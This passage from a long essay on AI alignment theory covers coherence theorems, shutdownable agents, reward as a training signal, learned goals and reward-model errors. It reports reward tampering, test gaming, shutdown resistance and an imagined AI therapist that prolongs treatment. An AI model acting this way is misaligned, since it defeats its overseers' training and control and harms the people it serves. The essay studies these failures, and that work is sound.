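Training is one plausible source of that pressure. A learner that developers grade on later outcomes scores poorly if it goes in circles, so training tends to remove the preferences that would make it do so. Limits on size are another source. A policy with no pattern would need a look-up table larger than the physical universe, so any machine that people can build has to use something more compact. One critic of Shah added that people will want long plans for unfamiliar situations, for instance to defend themselves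 against other dangerous AI, and that producing such plans is almost what "goal-directed" means.

Shah answered that these are claims about what people will build and how they will train it, which may well be true but don't follow from any theorem. Shah has since come to think that reinforcement learning probably does lead to goal-directed systems. The remaining dispute was about planning. Shah pointed to Google Maps, which finds good routes without trying to acquire anything. The critic replied that Google Maps uses a model its designers gave it, whereas a general planner has to build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources are useful.

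A utility function can also attach to actions as well as to the state of the world. Imagine a trading program that maximises profit, and a second program that earns a point for copying the first whenever the first would act legally, and for making no trade whenever it would not. The copying program maximises a utility function and competes well except where crime pays. Building it by imitation might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but not prohibitive. (It doesn't help if the original program is too dangerous to train.)

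Narrow scope can also make an AI safer, though it doesn't guarantee safety. Chess programs are far stronger than any person, yet they search only legal moves and never try to hack the tournament. But one commentator described how a program that learns its own search strategy might find that a very wide search early in the game improves its later play. The wide search would fill the computer's memory, the operating system would shut down other programs, and the chess program would have the freed memory for the rest of the game. This could happen even if the program represented nothing beyond the board.

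### Preferences without a utility function

Under Shah's argument, every machine still has a utility function, though perhaps a trivial one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed training agents to have no preference about when they shut down, argues that a capable agent might not have one.

One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is completeness, which requires that, given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of a person who might prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album to the other. If they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but they may still have no preference. Yet they prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because the album would need the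 same number as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, which must have different numbers. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such preferences are very common in ordinary life and that orthodox decision theory has no advice for people who have them.

The worry is that a trader could exploit the gap. An agent that starts with the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, since it has no preference between the two, and then swap the album for the bare egg for the same reason. It would then have lost a dollar. But the agent doesn't have to make either swap, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up the egg with the dollar, it may keep the album but may not take the bare egg. *There are no coherence theorems*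 proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, the rule protects it from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves related results for choices under uncertainty.

This weakens coherence arguments more than it may seem to. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed traps for agents that violate any of the other conditions, but he assumes completeness in constructing them.

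John Wentworth has argued that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replied that Wentworth had considered only agents that compare each offer with what they currently hold and ignore the options they have refused. Some philosophers call it irrational to let past options affect present choices. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this objection hardly matters, because an engineer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

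Thornley's own design stays fairly close to the standard model. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that ignores its influence on how long it will run. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips lets people shut it down, but still wants as many paperclips as it can get while it runs. Incomplete preferences can therefore remove the dangerous incentive to resist shutdown and still leave an agent that maximises a badly wrong U.

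Current models also don't seem to have this sort of incompleteness unless someone trains it into them. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports results from October 2026 in which four language models chose between shorter and longer runs of a task. Its measure of neutrality is 0 if a model always picks the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary reward training | After training for neutrality |
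|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

Ordinary reward training made all four models more consistent about length, the direction in which Grace's force would push them. This is unsurprising because the reward was the task score. The special training had the opposite effect and barely reduced the quality of the work chosen at each length. Its effect also carried over to a new kind of question, in which the models could sacrifice quality to influence when shutdown happened. The share of answers that did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training.

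### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner criticised the standard model on different grounds in 2022, by asking what reward does during training. In the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, the network acts, a reward follows, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. The network does not have to represent or compute the reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever produced the behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button exists. If it has come to care about tidy floors, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing. A person who loves their dog may likewise refuse a drug that would make them care only about the drug.

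Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for high reward, so it should produce machines that seek reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training favours seeking the goal and seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it.

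Theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks they have little bearing on real agents. If they applied to people, whose brains also learn from reward, anyone would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine. The theorems don't apply because they assume that the learner tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent.

If Turner is right, the reward model in RLHF should not be identified with U. It is a tool for shaping the policy, which may end up pursuing a different objective or none at all. Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and work instead on what training produces inside the network.

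The argument covers only some algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern rejected the argument for a broad range of other algorithms. Programs like AlphaZero search through possible futures and compare their estimated values, which is much closer to maximising. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, and suspects that whether other systems would do so depends on how much of their computation is search done while choosing an action.

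Turner has also given up one of his original arguments. In 2022 he thought that a network would form its values long before it had a concept of reward. But a language model's training text describes reward, and AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a machine whose main goal is reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led its model Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. Turner regards that as a different phenomenon, because a model can exploit a badly written task without having reward as a goal.

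### Goals that nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had drawn a related distinction between the objective used to train a network and the objective the network itself pursues. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself be an optimiser with its own objective. The two objectives can agree on every training example and diverge afterwards. In that case the network carries out the last step of the standard model, maximising a utility function U, but nobody wrote this U and it can't easily be read from the network. Turner's account permits this outcome but doesn't require it, since reward might instead produce a loose collection of habits and concerns, each active in its own circumstances.

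Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) but reach a far bleaker conclusion. They argue that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose what those systems will want. They also compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. An AI's wants might be related to its training just as indirectly, and the world that best satisfied them would then have no place for people.

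That conclusion depends on how arbitrary the learned goals are. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar covers the case where they are very arbitrary. A machine faces a new situation in which it can shut down or move into states that it never saw in training, including some to which it can keep returning. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those recurring states produces a function that favours carrying on, provided the machine gives enough weight to future rewards. Both functions fit the training data equally well. If they are also equally likely to be learned, shutting down is best in at most about half of cases. With nine recurring states, the same symmetry lowers that limit to about one in ten.

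Thorstad rejects the assumption that all possible behaviours in a new situation are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but having many such options doesn't make them unlikely to walk away. Neural networks also apply concepts such as theft to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly criticises Turner's earlier theorems on power-seeking. Knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has.

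Thorstad seems right that treating all reward functions as equally likely is a poor description of learning. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that learned goals be wrong in some respect that matters once a powerful system pursues them, not that they be random. The albino snake example involves a choice between familiar kinds of action, so good judgement there is weak evidence of good judgement about options that people have never considered, much as generated faces are weak evidence about the image a hard search would find.

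### Describing a character

Some developers now describe the system they want in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and it does not define good values as a fixed set of correct ones. Anthropic reasons that a model which understands why its developers want something can apply the point to situations that no rule covers. The document runs to 84 pages and is written primarily for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of it. Carlsmith's analysis of fragility asked what it would mean for a machine not to push its goals too far.

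Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. Firm rules therefore make most sense where mistakes would be very serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on authority. Instructions can come from OpenAI, the developer of an application or its user, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that decides which apply when they conflict. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's own aims can also conflict, since it wants models to be useful, avoid serious harm and protect its licence to operate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls the Model Spec a five-level deontological structure, meaning that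 it mostly governs which actions are permissible rather than which outcomes are best.

A hard constraint rules out trade-offs that a term in a utility function would allow. Suppose the benefit of answering a request is at most 100 points, and the penalty for breaking the constraint is 10,000. An expected-utility maximiser would accept up to a 1% chance of breaking it to gain the full 100 points. With a penalty of a million, it would accept a 0.01% chance. However large the penalty, it would still accept some chance, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require such a trade-off. A hard constraint does have to concern what the model knowingly does, or the model would refuse every request that carried the faintest risk.

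With these documents, developers state V differently and aim for a policy that doesn't maximise outcomes. It's less clear that the documents change how the policy is produced. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude itself uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. Those rankings are evidence about V, just as human comparisons are in RLHF. If developers use them to score a model's outputs and train it towards higher scores, the scoring method takes the place of U during training. Even in the Model Spec's section on "No other objectives", OpenAI still intends to optimise responses, for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

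A prose document works well as a statement of V because it can include reasons, doubts and guidance for when two principles clash. But the same kinds of errors that can enter between V and U can enter here. The document may describe the wrong character, the model that ranks the responses may misread it, or training may produce a network that behaves as described in familiar cases, but for reasons other than the intended ones. Anthropic wants the text to work as both a statement of ideals and a training tool, but a text that expresses admirable ideals can still be a poor training tool.

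### When a planner searches against a learned score

A developer who avoids the standard model in training may still rebuild it afterwards. A system that has to choose among long plans needs a way to compare them, and a researcher at the AI company Conjecture has argued that for any complicated real-world goal, the comparison has to come from a learned function.

According to this argument, the function would be hard to write by hand even for a goal as simple as making paperclips. If it scores what the machine's cameras see, paperclips out of sight count for nothing, so the machine would keep looking at the ones it has and lose points whenever it turned away to make more. New or broken sensors would also distort its scores. If the function scores the machine's internal picture of the world instead, the designers need to know in advance how a superintelligent machine will represent paperclips,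 and the function stops working whenever the machine learns a better way to represent things. Chess avoids these problems because the rules define what a position is and what counts as winning. Even there, a program can't search to the end of most games, so AlphaGo and its successors use a network that estimates how good a position is.

A learned score can be easier to correct than a fixed one, since people can supply more examples after deployment. But a planner that searches extensively tends to find the plans that the network overrates. Chess games end in a clear result, so a program that bases its plans on its own misjudgements loses games and learns from them. A plan for a company or a country may never produce such a clear result.

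The Conjecture researcher concluded that if the planner finds plans that exploit noise in the score, the machine's behaviour should become incoherent, and it would break down before it could efficiently pursue some alien goal. A commentator objected that the best decisions with respect to any utility function are coherent, however badly the function matches what people wanted. For instance, a learned score might come to depend only on the machine's sensor readings. That is a stable goal, and AIXI with a suitable reward would pursue it. The objection doesn't show which kind of failure is more common, but it means nobody can count on a broken U to disable the machine.

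A written constitution would not prevent this structure from arising. Suppose a company has a language model draft 1,000 plans, asks a copy of the model to grade each one against the constitution, and carries out the plan with the best grade. The grader acts as the learned utility function U and the selection step acts as the maximiser, although neither network was built as a utility function and each might behave well on its own. Drafting more plans puts more optimisation pressure on the grader's mistakes.

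### Telling the two pictures apart

Any record of behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits a model's past choices doesn't show that the model maximises it. A tester has to specify a fairly simple utility function in advance and check whether it predicts the model's choices in new settings.

Trading outcomes off at stable rates would be one sign that a model has such a U. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses prompts that ask a model to pick 1, 2 or 3 and award it that many points. Picking 3 also brings a period of human oversight, which the tester can vary from 0 to 10. Another version replaces oversight with shutdown. A maximiser that dislikes both should give up the extra point at some definite level of each, whatever the wording, and those two levels should predict how it trades oversight against shutdown directly. If a model splits its choices evenly between two options and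 still does so after one gains a small bonus, its preferences are incomplete and it is not simply indifferent.

Following a rule and pursuing an outcome require different actions when breaking the rule once would prevent others from breaking it more often. For example, a model might be able to stop five other systems from lying by telling one lie itself. It should lie if its goal is to minimise the number of lies in the world, but if it treats honesty as a constraint on its own conduct, it should refuse, even if the lie would stop fifty systems from lying.

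Turner has proposed a test of whether ordinary training produces reward optimisers, in which a system faces a clear choice between more reward with the task undone and a finished task with no extra reward. He would concede that it does if a system reliably took the reward, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. A system that did not meet both conditions could still be maximising something else, so that result would count against reward as a candidate for U but not against the standard model.

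Evidence from inside the network would be harder to explain away. If researchers found a component that rated possible futures, and altering it shifted the model's choices in the same direction across coding, negotiation and medical advice, the network would contain something very like U. If each alteration changed behaviour in only one kind of situation, the network would look more like Turner's collection of separate habits.

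## How a learned utility function comes to differ from what people value

The four views differ first on how close U can come to V. There is little reason to limit the maximiser if U can come very close to V, and nobody should build one if U will always be far from V. The difficulties begin before the learner has any evidence, because people's preferences may not combine into a single V.

### Whether there is a V to learn

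In decision theory, a preference is just an ordering of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences as they go, from values such as honesty, health and beauty, and that a utility function can only approximate these preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and emigrating scores 2 and 9. A utility function has to combine the two scores, so it needs a weight for each. Staying wins if freedom has more than half the weight, and emigrating wins if it has less. A person with no settled weight may have no preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps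 in their preferences. That person can still rule out another foreign country that scores 1 for freedom and 8 for security, because it is worse than the first at any weight.

Preferences also change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a machine can aim at what they would want if they knew more. But people may instead drift into new tastes, practise an art to come to love it, or stop wanting what an oppressive society will never allow. In these cases, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed, so the machine has no neutral way to choose between them.

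Different people's preferences conflict as well. The economist John Harsanyi considered a group of people who all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and share the same beliefs. If a machine also meets the conditions, and prefers whatever everyone in the group prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, but that requires a common unit for different people's utilities, just as Dewey's value learner needed a common unit for its candidate utility functions.

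In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah defended V against doubts of this kind by arguing that one can rank all sequences of actions and construct a utility function that the best sequence maximises. The ranking could be incomplete, because the construction needs only a sequence that no other beats. Someone would still have to find out which sequence is best. One participant objected that "best" refers to a standard nobody can describe, so whoever did the ranking would always worry about having got it wrong. Shah accepted that the word was normative, but still thought that a best way of making these judgements exists in principle.

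Shah also accepted that a person's values can depend on which moral argument they hear first. Shah said that if different experiences would have given a person different values, this is a problem for any scheme in which an AI optimises expected utility, not only for value learning. One could start from the person as they are today, but their values might still develop in several directions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up V as a target and instead hold each system to standards that suit its role. A good assistant, for example, would explain the choice about emigrating and leave the person to make it. A less drastic response is to treat V as a range of utility functions, covering the different weights and histories that a person could accept. No learner can be more precise than that range. But large errors would still count as errors, because no version of V that the railway's owners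 would accept ranks the crash above an ordinary journey.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose that V exists, at least as a range, and that a machine tries to learn it by watching people. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers on the subject, characterised every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for it. The same is true of any other constant reward, so constant rewards fit any behaviour and can't explain why a person acted as they did. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

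This rule assumes that the person chooses well. Someone who walks to work through a park may enjoy the park or may just want to get to work, and a learner can find out which by watching on a day when the park is closed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an ambiguity that arises once people can make mistakes and that no amount of watching removes.

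They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including biases and blunders. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. Suppose it has watched someone order tea instead of coffee every morning for years and can predict the order with certainty. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the person | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How the person chooses | What a maximiser would serve |
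|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher score | Tea |
| Irrational coffee lover | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower score | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Orders tea regardless | Either |

If the person is a rational tea lover but the machine models them as an irrational coffee lover, it will serve coffee every morning. Its regret is 2, the most this example allows. Adding drinks to the menu doesn't help distinguish the two accounts. If the tea lover scores juice at 0.5, the coffee lover scores it at −0.5, and both accounts predict the same order from every menu.

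Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine a person's reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A machine can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because for any policy it might follow, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

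The paper's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses, which is how scientists avoid silly ones, doesn't rule out accounts like the irrational coffee lover. The paper measures an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program can turn the tea lover into the coffee lover just by reversing the scores and the planner, so the two accounts have nearly the same length. The creature of habit is also among the shortest accounts, since its program contains little besides the behaviour. A faithful account of a real person has to include how much each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If a faithful account needs 100 bits more than one based on habit, a learner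 that halves an account's probability for every extra bit will assign it a probability about 10^30 times lower.

The claim that faithful accounts are so long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples like the social security numbers and with evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Simplicity again depends on the language used to measure it, but designing a language that favours the true account would require already knowing that account.

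The learner lacks a rule about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a rule a normative assumption. They note that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what a third person wants and where that person went wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. This seems to rule out the irrational coffee lover, who could do better by tossing a coin, which takes no thought. It also allows for Russell's chess player, who wanted to win but couldn't calculate every line. It less clearly rules out a person who wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, because such a person never errs and hardly needs to think. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which today's biases made sense in an ancestral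 environment. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Another possible assumption is that people are right in what they say about how they want their lives to go, and that anything else they do may be mistaken. Shah thought this was better than most such assumptions but said it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The participant who proposed the assumption agreed, and said they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

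Designers have to assume something, and the theorem implies that an error in their assumption passes into U, where observing more of the same behaviour can't remove it. The theorem doesn't show that modest assumptions will fail.

### What a reward model assumes about its raters

Developers who train reward models build in an assumption of this kind through the RLHF formula that links scores to choices. A fuller version of the formula adds a number λ for how reliably raters choose the better response:

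P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (U(A) − U(B))))

At λ = 0 raters choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect reliability. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) presents the usual version, which omits λ. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Developers then adjust the network until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 80% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

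The choices determine only the product of λ and the gap. A majority of 73% fits a gap of 1 with λ = 1, or a gap of 10 with much less reliable raters, at λ = 0.1. It also fits a gap of −1 with λ = −1, where raters tend to pick what they like less, as the irrational coffee lover does. Setting λ to 1 sensibly excludes those perverse raters, but it also treats people as equally reliable about everything. Suppose that λ is really 2 for poems and 0.5 for computer code. An improvement worth 1 point then raises a poem's learned score by 2 and a program's by only 0.5, so the reward model weights the poem's improvement four times as heavily.

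The formula also assumes that raters' errors are random and favour neither answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people err systematically. Suppose a confident answer contains a subtle mistake that most raters miss, so 70% of them prefer it to a correct answer. The fitted score puts the wrong answer ahead by about 0.85. More data narrows the margin of error on that figure, from about 0.43 either way with 100 raters to 0.004 with a million, but doesn't correct the ranking.

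Sometimes raters disagree because they want different things. The fitted gap between two responses then reflects the size of the majority, not how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 people in 100 would each gain 1 point from response A, and the other 20 would each lose 10. A reduces the total by 120 points, yet if everyone chooses the response that is better for them, the reward model scores A 1.39 higher than the alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a form of discrimination to which most raters are insensitive, so the people it harms are outvoted. They suggest giving more weight to those whom a response would affect most directly, which requires a moral judgement that the raters' choices don't provide.

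Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers seldom ask raters what they want overall. A typical question is how well a response follows its instructions, and the answers can be a poor guide to whether anyone should have given those instructions, even when they are a good guide to how well the response followed them. A reward model trained on such answers therefore measures something narrower than V, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to be unreliable outside the context in which developers collected the answers.

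### Means that look like ends

A reward model can learn the wrong values even from raters who never make a mistake, if they choose with the future in mind. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she prefers their taste, but it should look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes their taste and chose them for her health.

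Van Roy's lecture notes show how the confusion enters a reward model. A robot moves around a grid in which only the top right corner carries a reward. Two short clips that end before the robot reaches the corner both have a total reward of zero, so the standard formula predicts that people will be indifferent between them. But people would prefer the clip in which the robot is heading for the corner. To account for their choices, the fitting procedure has to assign some reward to squares on the way.

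That may sound harmless, or even helpful, since the robot gets encouragement for doing what a person would do. Marklund and colleagues constructed a world with three states to show that it can be disastrous:

| State | True reward per step | What the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave for the intermediate state, with a small chance of success at each step |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
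| Goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state on the next step |

Let M be 20 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1 in 100 per step. The intended policy is to keep moving. Under it, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. In general, if the chance of leaving is ε, the average per step is ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

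Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1. On the learned reward, a machine that keeps moving scores 21 / 102, or about 0.21 per step. A machine that reaches the intermediate state and stays there scores 1 per step, so a maximiser never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 per step, which is the lowest average possible in this world and worse than the 0 per step it would get by staying in the common state forever.

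A smaller error would have the same effect. Staying in the intermediate state has the higher learned utility whenever that state's learned reward exceeds about 0.2, because the machine can collect that reward at every step but reaches the goal only once in 102 steps.

Marklund and colleagues also consider a learned reward that mixes the true reward with expected future reward. In this world, they measure expected future reward as the total reward above the long-run average that a person can expect from a given state onwards, if the machine follows the intended policy. With the common state set at 0, the intermediate state is at about 18.6 and the goal at about 19.8. A person loses a point when the machine is in the intermediate state, but anyone who sees it there knows that the goal is one step away. The table shows what happens as the share of expected future reward in the mixture increases.

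| Share of expected future reward | Learned reward of the intermediate state | Policy a maximiser chooses | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | Keep moving | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | Keep moving | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.96 | Stay in the intermediate state | −1 |
| 100% | 18.6 | Stay in the intermediate state | −1 |

The mixture does no harm when the share is below about 6%, but above that the machine does as badly as possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that this worst outcome occurs for any fixed share, however small, if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

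Standard fitting can produce the bottom row of that table. In the paper's model of choice, people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the expected future reward from the state where it ends, while the standard formula counts only the rewards within it. Suppose that people compare pairs of single steps, with both steps in a pair starting from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states together. The starting state's reward cancels out, so only the difference in expected future reward between the two states that the steps lead to can explain the choice. The fitting procedure treats this as a difference in reward, so the learned reward equals expected future reward plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons would not fix the problem. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and expected future reward, which the table shows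 can be just as bad.

The result about standard fitting holds in any world with a finite number of states, but the theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues think real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind, but they expect anticipation to influence these models heavily. The danger should be greatest where a machine can rarely revisit the states people care about but can linger in promising ones. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stopped at the top rung and stayed. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with compulsions to delay acting on them for a minute, but never builds up to a cure because that would end the sessions.

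One remedy is to change the formula. Marklund and Van Roy proposed learning two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for expected future reward, so that the learner can attribute Alice's choice of vegetables to her health. But the two would have to be separated almost perfectly in a world where a 6% mixture ruins the result. Designers of hand-written rewards have long added reward for progress and subtracted the same amount for going back, so that a machine gains nothing by going in circles. For learned rewards, Knox and colleagues similarly found that the best policy stays the same if the reward captures exactly how each action compares with the best one available, instead of how promising each state is. But their agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this comparison.

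### What models learn from human text

Optimists argue that a learner no longer has to infer values from choices alone. In 2014 nobody could define happiness in computer code, as *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) points out, whereas a language model learns what the word means from how people use it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that writers typically describe actions their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that predicts their words learns their values along with their knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and how ideas such as help and harm relate. On this account, training with human feedback mostly selects among values the model has already learned.

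People often write about their own and other people's mistakes, and this could supply the evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. For example, someone who complains that they ordered tea out of habit when they wanted coffee gives evidence about which account of their behaviour is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have doubts about utility functions, but they also think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts.

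Some evidence supports the optimists. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted language models to act as people with particular values and gave them a standard questionnaire. Schwartz's theory in psychology arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Every model's answers reproduced this circle, and the correlations between values closely matched those in human data. This shows that the models have learned how human values relate to one another, though a model following a prompt needn't hold those values. Cosmos Institute cites a comparison of how well models predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games before and after training with feedback. The models from before the training predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one in games with several rounds, where reciprocity and retaliation matter, but those from after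 it did better in one-shot games.

Values from pretraining also seem to persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies they had learned in pretraining. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how good the early values are. Cosmos Institute accepts that models inherit people's bad habits too, such as cutting corners under pressure.

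Other measurements suggest that the finished models don't match people's values very closely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the values of leading models with those of people around the world. Closed models were 87% further from the human average than people typically are from one another, and open ones 43% further. Most of the leading models clustered near an extreme profile made up of values that people publicly endorse. An optimist can fairly reply that nobody wants a powerful system to be as selfish as the average person, but this leaves open whether V is the values people endorse or the ones they act on. People endorse patience and generosity more than they practise them, and a machine that maximised the values they endorse might give them a life few of them would choose.

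*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured language about agency (roughly, pursuing one's own goals), while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured language about communion, or getting on with others. The difference remained when the models were trained on the same human comparisons with the same procedure. This supports the claim that pretraining shapes values. It also means that the same evidence E produced two different versions of U. At most one of them can match V exactly, and the human comparisons didn't correct the other.

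*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports that its author was undecided at first and moved significantly towards the pessimists because of how 22 models answered questions about themselves. Such answers are weak evidence either way, since training influences what models say about themselves.

Cosmos Institute says its view would be undermined if models fresh from pretraining showed no particular tendency towards human behaviour, however they were prompted, or if developers could align a system that had never encountered human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they align a language model. Either finding would show that human text contributes little. But even if neither turns out to be true, U could still be far from V, because human text may contribute something but not enough.

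A more demanding test would use cases like Alice's, in which we can't tell from past choices whether a person values something as a means or as an end. Experimenters could ask a few hundred people to choose between foods, and then offer them a pill that provides all the health benefits of vegetables. Some would switch to ice cream and others wouldn't. A model that has learned what people value should be able to predict, from what they have written about food and health, which of them will switch, even though their earlier choices were the same. If models from different developers all did this well, they would have learned from human text an assumption that can't be learned from behaviour.

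The experimenters should then train a reward model from the same network, using only the earlier choices and the standard formula, and check whether it still separates taste from health. Marklund and colleagues' proof gives a reason to doubt that it will, because with enough comparisons the formula determines the result, however good the starting point. If the distinction disappeared as the number of comparisons grew, developers would have a training target that misrepresents what Alice values, even though the network they started with could represent it correctly.

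## Errors that are small everywhere and errors that are small only on average

Whatever causes U to differ from V, the difference matters only if it affects which outcome the maximiser picks. Two people can therefore agree about how accurate a learned utility function will be and still disagree about how much harm its errors will do. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are small on every outcome or only on average.

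### Errors that stay small everywhere

Suppose U is within e of V on every outcome that the machine could bring about. Let b be the outcome with the highest V, and c the outcome with the highest U, which a maximiser chooses. Then

V(c) ≥ U(c) − e ≥ U(b) − e

U(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

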